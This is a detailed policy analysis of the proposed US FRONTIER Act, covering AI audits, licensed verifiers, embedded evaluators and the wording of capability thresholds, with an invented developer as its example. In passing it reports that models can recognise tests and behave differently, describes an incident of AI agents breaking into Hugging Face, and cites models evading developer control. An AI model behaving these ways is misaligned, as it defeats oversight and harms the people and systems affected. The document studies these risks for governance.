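Both kinds of assessor would have a right of access to the materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, but under different restrictions. A developer could forbid the compliance auditor to take notes, make copies or remove papers, and could require it to read everything on the developer's premises. Restrictions on an IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

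That last duty helps readers tell a clean result from one the assessor reached with half the files missing. But the July text has no quick way to settle a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. If Elm refused to hand over its internal-use logs, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue for penalties and an injunction, but a six-month assessment might be over before a court ruled. Representative Trahan's revised summary of November 19 addresses this problem by guaranteeing evaluators access, though the bill text will have to define what the guarantee covers.

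*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of non-public information that an auditor may need, including the model's internals and training process, governance records, interviews with staff and the company's allocation of compute. The allocation can show whether a company that promised thorough safety testing gave its testers enough chips to do it. The paper suggests protecting secrets by having a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarize material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor who relied on such a summary would have to check the system that wrote it, particularly if the company under audit supplied that system.

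### Findings, corrections and redactions

An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it judged that the risks required it. The timetable after each report is short:

- On day 0, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording after seeing it and before the government does.
- By day 14, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
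- Within seven days of that answer, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By day 30, the developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO decides between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must notify both parties within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or check that a correction was made. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

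Short of that emergency, the bill is weak on corrections. Section 5 penalizes a developer that fails to hire an IVO, grant access, answer the report or publish it, but does not plainly require the developer to adopt the recommendations. Elm could reply on day 14 that it will raise its testing from 40 hours to 60, and the IVO could write a week later that 60 hours is still inadequate. Both documents would go to the federal government while the model stayed on sale. The Under Secretary could close this gap, because the bill tells that office to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but Congress would be leaving the central question to a regulation. Fathom, which supports the bill and its licensed verifiers, also wants the government to have more tools for pushing companies to fix identified gaps early.

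The compliance report, by contrast, goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to federal officials and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The text is less clear about who sees the unredacted report. Under the audit clause, officials get only a redacted report, even on request, but the general clause on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes. The most natural reading is that the Under Secretary sees the whole audit but the Attorney General does not. The text clearly allows both to demand the full version of an IVO's report and its supporting materials.

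The public would see less, because developers may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details, their risk-prevention mechanisms and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. In Elm's case, the method that worked in the sixth hour should obviously be redacted. It is less clear whether the public may learn that any method worked, because a company could also describe that fact as information about its risk-prevention mechanisms. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. If an official thinks that a redaction in an IVO's report goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. Journalists and researchers have no right to such a review, and the bill exempts the IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests.

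### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. Written as a formula, a model with expected yearly benefits *B* passes if

*B* > *p* × *L*,

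where *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause.

Suppose Elm's model will bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the catastrophe in question is an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, which is close to the figures US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, *L* is $10 trillion. The model passes if the yearly probability is below

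$20 billion / $10 trillion = 0.2 percent,

or one in 500. No assessor can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. If the evidence fits anything from 0.02 percent to 2 percent, the expected loss lies between $2 billion and $200 billion, and the model passes easily or fails badly depending on which end the assessor favors.

The standard has another defect that better estimates would not fix. Suppose the assessor puts the risk at 0.1 percent, so the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. Suppose also that Elm could cut that risk by 90 percent with a $50 million filter but has declined to build it. The model still passes, because its benefits exceed the expected loss. A standard that compared the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it prevents would require the filter, which removes $9 billion of expected loss. The bill's standard allows a model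 more risk the more useful it is, and the most useful models will often be the most capable.

The benefit estimate is also uncertain. If Elm's customers could switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, the release adds far less than $20 billion, and the text does not specify whether to count the total benefit or only the added benefit. A biosecurity specialist also has no particular skill in forecasting economic benefits, so the IVO might have to use the developer's estimate.

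Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves this weighing to companies with a strong incentive to release. The IVO does give a second opinion on the developer's calculation, but it does not have to do so before a release. Elm could launch a model the day after a report and sell it for almost six months before the next report, unless the IVO saw reason to issue a supplement or the Under Secretary ordered an extra review.

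An assessor could still do useful work under this standard by concentrating on the mitigation. The assessor can test how long a skilled attacker needs to defeat a filter, whether a thief could copy the weights, and whether Elm would notice either event. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could turn the balance of benefits and risks into specific tests of this kind, and add a duty to adopt any safeguard whose burden is small relative to the risk it removes. Without such rules, two competent IVOs could examine the same company and, in good faith, reach very different conclusions.

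### Audit duties in other laws

| Law or proposal | Outside check | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No audit; the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Probably none that requires an outsider | Duties begin January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly third-party audit | First audits due in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Voluntary |
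| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yearly compliance audit; IVO reports at least every six months for the top tier | Before the House |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Independent evaluators test the most capable models | In conference committee |
| AB 1 (California) | State-assigned embedded evaluators | Introduced December 7 |

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties in assessing catastrophic risk and safeguards, and its model reports to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. Illinois does require an audit, but no Illinois official or assessor has to decide whether the audited framework is adequate. Elm would pass the Illinois audit on the 40-hour promise and face no further questions about it.

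The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, concentrates on testing models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception allows for how few evaluators there are, but it also means that a shortage of them reduces the scrutiny of models without delaying their release. Signatories also agree to review whether they have followed their own framework and whether that framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act covers the same two questions, but under the Code the company does this review itself.

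*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state Senate passed a requirement for these evaluations on July 24 as part of an economic development bill. The House version does not include it. A conference committee has had both versions since July 30, and the requirement fails if the two chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027.

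Several of these regimes also rely on internal audit, in which a company's own staff check the work of other teams. A good internal auditor reports to the board rather than to the managers who want the release, and can look at anything on any day without negotiating access. At Elm, an internal auditor could have noticed in the first week that staff were using an untested model. But Elm can reassign or dismiss that person. One of the best questions the FRONTIER Act's outside auditor can ask when examining internal controls is what happened the last time an internal auditor objected to a release.

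### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits with the same conclusion may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much of the company's account an auditor had to take on faith:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 adds more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a view of the company as a whole. The paper wants the leading developers to reach this level soon.
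- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would remove more assumptions. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible.

At the lower levels, Elm's auditor would largely accept the session logs as Elm presented them. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody at Elm had edited the logs or hidden a second, more capable model. A yearly review of documents falls far short of that, and the authors want companies and governments to pay for research into methods that could establish it. Until such methods exist, an audit protects well against carelessness but much less well against deliberate deception.

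The paper also proposes that auditors examine the whole company. An assessor who tests a model thoroughly can still draw the wrong conclusion if the danger lies in weak security or in internal uses that outsiders never see. The proposed scope is wider than the FRONTIER Act's and includes theft of user data, faulty outputs and people becoming addicted to AI. These harms are real, but one audit that covered them all would divide scarce experts among very different problems. The paper partly allows for this by letting individual audits specialize, as long as the system as a whole leaves no gaps.

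The paper is surely right that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change models, filters and surrounding software. It therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports come close to this for the top tier, but a yearly audit like Illinois's does not.

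### Choosing and paying the auditor

Arthur Andersen had all the access it needed at Enron, but it also depended on Enron for audit fees and consulting work. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, but the audited company still pays the auditor.

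Better evidence on payment comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors re-measure some of the results. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. It is also much easier to re-measure a smokestack's emissions than to check a judgment about catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment gives strong reason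 to doubt that auditors will stay honest out of professional pride when the client decides whether to hire them again.

The FRONTIER Act's July text deals with only part of this. It bans fees that depend on the result, so Elm cannot pay a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still want Elm to hire it again next year. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding to regulations. Each applicant for a license would also propose its own benchmarks and methods. Fathom praises this because competing verifiers can improve their methods while the government holds them all to one public standard. Competition would work well if developers wanted the most rigorous assessment, but developers that want the least trouble could look for the licensed verifier with the most lenient methods.

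Under Trahan's November summary, the government would make that choice by assigning evaluators. This is the most valuable of the reported changes to the audit system because evaluators would no longer fear losing a client. The summary does not specify who would set the fee or who would collect it. A levy on covered developers, paid into a common fund, would work well with assignment and cost taxpayers nothing. Brundage and colleagues recommend further protections: standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction.

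### Licensing the licensed

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is a stricter test than independence from one client. The top tier contains only a handful of companies, all of them AI developers, so an IVO that audits only them will earn all of its income from the industry it must be independent of. The regulations will have to specify how such an IVO can qualify as independent. One answer would be for the government to assign IVOs to developers and for a common fund to pay them.

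Under the bill, the grounds on which an IVO must lose its license include misleading plans, loss of independence, obsolete methods and, most importantly, verifying models that turn out not to meet the standard. An IVO can defend itself against that last charge if it identified the weakness, recommended an adequate correction and can show that the developer ignored it. This encourages assessors to report weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable one. A report with 200 recommendations of equal weight would not help anyone decide what to fix.

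Revocation matters more because an IVO would have little to fear from lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from suit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A good argument for some protection is that no small nonprofit could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But under this rule even gross carelessness would bring no liability. Brundage and colleagues favor narrower safe harbors that apply only to auditors who follow established best practice, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

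A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a license when nobody else can take over the work. The pool of experts is small, and they move between employers. *Trust but Verify*, the November report by Ziosi and others on California's law, calls for the state to strengthen its assessment ecosystem. Its list of affiliations shows that, since doing the work, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53. These moves are not improper, but a strict rule on past ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who know how a frontier developer works.

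The FRONTIER Act eases the shortage by letting an IVO subcontract specialized work, such as biology testing, while remaining responsible for the result. Subcontractors must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The bill also gives developers a generous deadline for hiring an IVO. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of June. If the first IVO with room for a client were then licensed on January 1, 2028, existing top-tier developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of that year. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

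### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders usually get a model too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The risk also depends heavily on procedures that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. On Apollo's account, testing the final version could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble started much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this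 conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing does not depend on who does the evaluating.

Anthropic has gone furthest in trying the idea. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

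Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent assessor. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when customers trust AI products. It might therefore struggle to meet the FRONTIER Act's test of independence from the industry. But a firm that large can afford to lose a client, which a small evaluator often cannot. Anthropic pays for the work, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

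In October Anthropic began giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment from Anthropic and can publish their conclusions without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

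The two reports are compatible, but the value of the freedom to publish depends on how strictly redactions are limited. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about cutting a paragraph, no public official could settle the dispute, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary review the redaction. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, which it entered voluntarily. About two months of experience at one company is too little to show whether embedded evaluators find problems that ordinary audits miss.

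Public supervision of this kind already exists in banking. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) adapts it in *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a developer named Unicorn AI. A standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works inside the company, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Because they are there every day, they notice when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why. A separate group of government specialists tests the models with its own tools. The separation is sensible because examiners who work alongside a company's staff for two years may come to see its problems as the staff do, while visiting specialists spend less time with them.

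California may become the first state to require embedded evaluators. The *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) describes AB 1 as strengthening SB 53. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Under that rule, Elm's biosecurity test would have taken place three months earlier, and an evaluator on the premises could have confirmed that it happened.

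The bill has unusually strong backing for one so new. Mowshowitz reports that the Assembly speaker is a co-author and that the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. He also endorses the bill himself, expecting the legislature to fix its technical problems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for legislation on embedded evaluators. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists them separately from testing and auditing, which implies that a developer should have both. Whether California could enforce such a rule depends partly on Congress. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act's July text would probably block AB 1, but the floor preemption in Trahan's November summary could let it stand.

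## How capability thresholds are worded

To judge whether a model has become dangerous, an auditor needs a threshold to compare it with, usually a sentence or two in the developer's safety framework. Developers word these thresholds very differently, and the auditor's conclusion can depend heavily on what a company means by "significant" or "meaningful".

### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is typical. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' published frameworks. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and it compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

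A complete threshold has five parts, and this one has four of them:

- Who gets the help: a novice with some technical training.
- With what task: creating a known threat. The wording does not mention releasing it.
- Compared with what: the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.
- How much help: "meaningful", with no number attached.
- How severe the harm: missing. A known chemical threat could be a nerve agent that kills thousands or a gas that sickens the people in one room.

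Each part matters because the expected harm in a year is roughly

*R* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *H*,

where *N* is the number of people or groups who could try, *a* is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm if it does. Here is the sum for two invented kinds of attacker.

| | Novices | Well-funded programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number who could try | 1,000,000 | 20 |
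| Chance that each tries in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 3% | 12% |
| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Extra expected deaths per year | 200 | 20,000 |

Both groups make one attempt a year on average, and the model raises each group's chance of success by two percentage points, but the extra harm from the programs is a hundred times greater. A threshold that required the chance of success to at least double would cover the novices, whose chance triples, but not the programs, whose chance rises by a fifth.

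A model can also change the other numbers. If an attack that used to look hopeless starts to look feasible, more people may try it. If twice as many novices try, the extra expected deaths from their attempts rise from 200 to 500 a year, and a trial that measured only success would not detect the difference.

### Thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two weapons thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

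The threshold for novel weapons is much more specific. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts without whom most groups cannot now develop new weapons. Footnotes describe the group as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. They also define the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm as an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

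The table sets these beside thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind (version 3.0 of its framework) and Microsoft, in the wording that METR quotes.

| Threshold | Who | Task | Baseline | How much help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon | Not stated | "Significantly" | "Catastrophic" |
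| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Design and use a new weapon | AI models of 2023 | Replaces a leading specialist | COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a novel threat, or complete a synthesis without human help | Not stated | Enables it | "Highly dangerous" for novel threats |
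| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios for all four kinds of weapon | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm | "Severe" |
| Microsoft, High | A person with a STEM education, or an expert | A known threat, or for the expert a novel one | Not stated at this level | "Meaningful" | Not stated |

None of the six gives the number of attackers or the probability that they will try. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the formula because expected harm depends on both, but whoever applies it has to estimate them. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is probably the easiest to debate productively, since biosecurity experts given descriptions of a team and a specialist can discuss whether the team still needs to hire the specialist. They need a definition of "meaningful" before they can do much with that term.

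More detail also makes changes easier to see, though not always easier to interpret. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic model card, gives an earlier version of the novel-weapons threshold, which covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The wording probably changed in May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) recorded a revision meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The current version requires less harm but also requires the model to replace a leading specialist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach overall.

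Anthropic's previous policy also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current policy's thresholds do not. The company still addresses them in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's SB 53. According to Anthropic, that framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offense and for all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compliance auditor would check whichever document the developer published to satisfy the law, which may well not be the voluntary policy that most outsiders read and quote.

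*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The paper found that thresholds often depend on words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks. But much of the vagueness was avoidable even then, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, three times the median.

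### Cyber thresholds

Cyber thresholds usually describe what a model can do by itself, whereas weapons thresholds describe how much it helps a person. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and a model reaches the one called High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, according to the text ailabwatch quotes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The model might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

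OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold. It can find zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, and build working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", which read literally would exclude a model that found only the worst flaws. OpenAI surely didn't intend that, so an auditor would have to decide how to interpret the phrase.

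Leaving out the attacker makes some sense here. If the model can do the whole job, its user needs no skill, and *N* becomes almost everyone with access. Leaving out the harm is harder to justify, because a flaw that exposes a shop's mailing list and one that shuts down a power station differ enormously in *H*. The word "critical" narrows the range of harm somewhat, but OpenAI does not specify how many systems are "many" or how well defended a hardened one must be.

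Other developers have written even less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, monitors for when a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". A model that writes convincing phishing emails has already passed that point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges on behalf of the big developers that setting cyber thresholds can be hard.

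A capability threshold can be worded so that it is measurable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, proposes a tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The test is whether a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Two auditors with the same results would nearly always agree on whether a model had passed. But the test measures something a little different from the danger, because it leaves out the cost condition and because success on practice challenges may not predict success against a live network that defenders are monitoring.

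### The statutory definition

The FRONTIER Act is most precise about harm, the part that companies tend to leave vague: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm by doing at least one of the following:

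- provide help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is "not publicly available"
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill's harm figures are far below the ones companies use. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, more than 100,000 times the bill's figure. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under the bill but fall far below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledges this difference. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense of the most extreme harms and leaves statutory definitions to its separate compliance documents.

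Even a precise number leaves room for argument. Suppose criminals use a model to lock the computers of 200 hospitals over a month, costing each hospital $10 million. The total is $2 billion, but the bill does not define an incident, so a developer could describe the campaign as 200 small incidents. Much of the cost would be lost income. The bill includes intangible property and excludes falls in the value of shares, but it is unclear whether lost income counts as damage to property. The bill gives little detail on the other parts of a threshold. It does not specify an attacker, and its only standard for both the probability of harm and the model's share in causing it is the word "material".

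The better reading of "not publicly available" is that the baseline leaves out other AI models. A second clause excludes information only if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", and those words would have almost no purpose if help from rival models already counted as publicly available. Read alone, however, "not publicly available" could excuse any model whose help people can already get from a rival, particularly from an open-weight model. Congress could remove the doubt by using the longer phrase in both places.

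The clause also covers only information, but a model can help in other ways. For example, it can use public facts from a virology textbook to work out why one person's batch failed, which no published source explains.

### What the auditor inherits

Like SB 53, the bill lets each large developer choose its own thresholds, so developers don't have to use this definition. Neither text requires the thresholds to be measurable. The European Union's Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, also lets companies write their own, but its signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

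For example, an audit might examine a promise by Elm, the invented developer from the previous section, to add stronger filters if a model gives novices "meaningful" help with dangerous laboratory work. In a trial large enough to be reliable, 12 percent of novices complete a task using the internet alone and 20 percent complete it with the model. Elm decides that an eight-point increase is not meaningful and releases the model without the filters.

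The compliance auditor can confirm that Elm ran the trial and that the right people made the decision, but has no basis for calling the decision a breach. If the framework had set the limit at five points, the auditor could have used the same trial to prove a violation. An IVO could reject "meaningful" as inadequate, but a developer in the middle tier would not have an IVO.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks must address thresholds. The Under Secretary could therefore remedy the problem without new legislation by requiring every threshold to cover all five parts, with a number or a worked example for each.

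### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. If that baseline includes other AI models, many small additions can add up to a large one. For example, if an attacker has a 2 percent chance of success without AI, and every developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the chance by at most two percentage points over the best existing model, a series of models could raise it far above 2 percent while each one follows the rule.

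| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Rise over the previous release | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2% | | |
| First | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |

No single release exceeds the two-point limit, but together the five raise the chance of success by five points. With one attempt a year and 10,000 deaths from each successful attempt, expected deaths rise from 200 to 700 a year. If the increase had been measured against a world without AI, the third release would have exceeded the limit.

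The result is the same whether one company makes all five releases or five companies make one each, but with several companies, nobody is responsible for the total. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

Developers have a serious reason to consider rivals' models when they word their thresholds. If a rival already sells a model that gives an attacker the same help, holding back a second one prevents very little harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

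In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. It dropped that promise in the 2026 version, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

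The argument is strongest when the rival model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. It is much weaker when the rival sells access from its own servers, since that company could still add a filter or a regulator could order it to. Two such companies could each use the other's release to excuse their own, although both models would be safer if both companies added safeguards. A regulator that oversees every large developer can require all of them to add safeguards, so it has little reason to adopt a solution designed for a single company that can't control its rivals.

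Anthropic puts conditions on its use of marginal risk. Its regular risk reports must still discuss the absolute risk that remains. If a marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must also compare competitors' models and safeguards, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Considering both kinds of risk is sensible because absolute risk shows how dangerous the situation is, while marginal risk helps show what a single company can do about it.

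Fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023, stops the drift but leaves out later changes unrelated to the model, such as cheaper laboratory services and different search engines. An assessor who compares an attacker in 2026 with one in 2021 will credit the model with five years of unrelated progress. The bill's phrase about sources other than a foundation model is better, as is Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI, because both allow the baseline to include these changes while still excluding AI models.

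### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm or on the probability of a given harm, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. People ultimately care about risk, so a risk threshold seems the more natural choice for a law.

The formula shows why companies avoid it. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add no more than 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks by novices. With one attempt a year and 10,000 deaths from each success, models could raise the chance of success by at most

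20 / (1 × 10,000) = 0.2 percentage points.

If there were really ten attempts a year, the limit would fall to 0.02 points. A laboratory trial can estimate how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a task, but not how many people want to commit mass murder. A developer that stated a risk threshold could pass or fail its own model by changing its guess about the number of attempts.

Stelling and colleagues recommend using both. In the scheme they draw on, a company first states its risk tolerance, then pairs a measurable indicator of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. Elm might decide that if more than 15 percent of novices can complete a certain protocol with the model, skilled attackers must need at least 200 hours to defeat its filters. Elm would have to explain why those numbers keep the risk within its tolerance. The explanation would include guesses about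 attackers, which an assessor could see and dispute. If Elm stated only a capability threshold, it would make the same guesses without writing them down.

The "risk thresholds" in the FRONTIER Act are in effect capability thresholds, because they test whether a model has a dangerous capability. The bill's only real risk standard is its requirement that an IVO weigh benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

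### Before or after safeguards

A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses poses less risk than one that would comply, even though both have the capability. Whether it has reached a threshold therefore depends on whether the assessor tests it with its safeguards on or off.

Suppose a developer's own rule requires filters once a model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Without safeguards, its model raises that chance by ten points. Filters stop 95 percent of attackers, which cuts the average rise to half a point. If the developer tests the model with the filters on, the model has not reached the threshold, so the developer could remove the filters without breaking its rule. The rise would then return to ten points.

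A developer should test a model without safeguards to find out which safeguards it needs, and with them to decide whether it is safe to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* roughly follows this approach. A model's capabilities determine whether it is rated High or Critical, and the company then judges the likelihood of severe harm with safeguards in place. OpenAI could therefore rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, as *Path to Astra* (2026) reports, and release it two days later with stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a large developer to assess capability first, then review the results and the mitigation before deciding on release or internal use.

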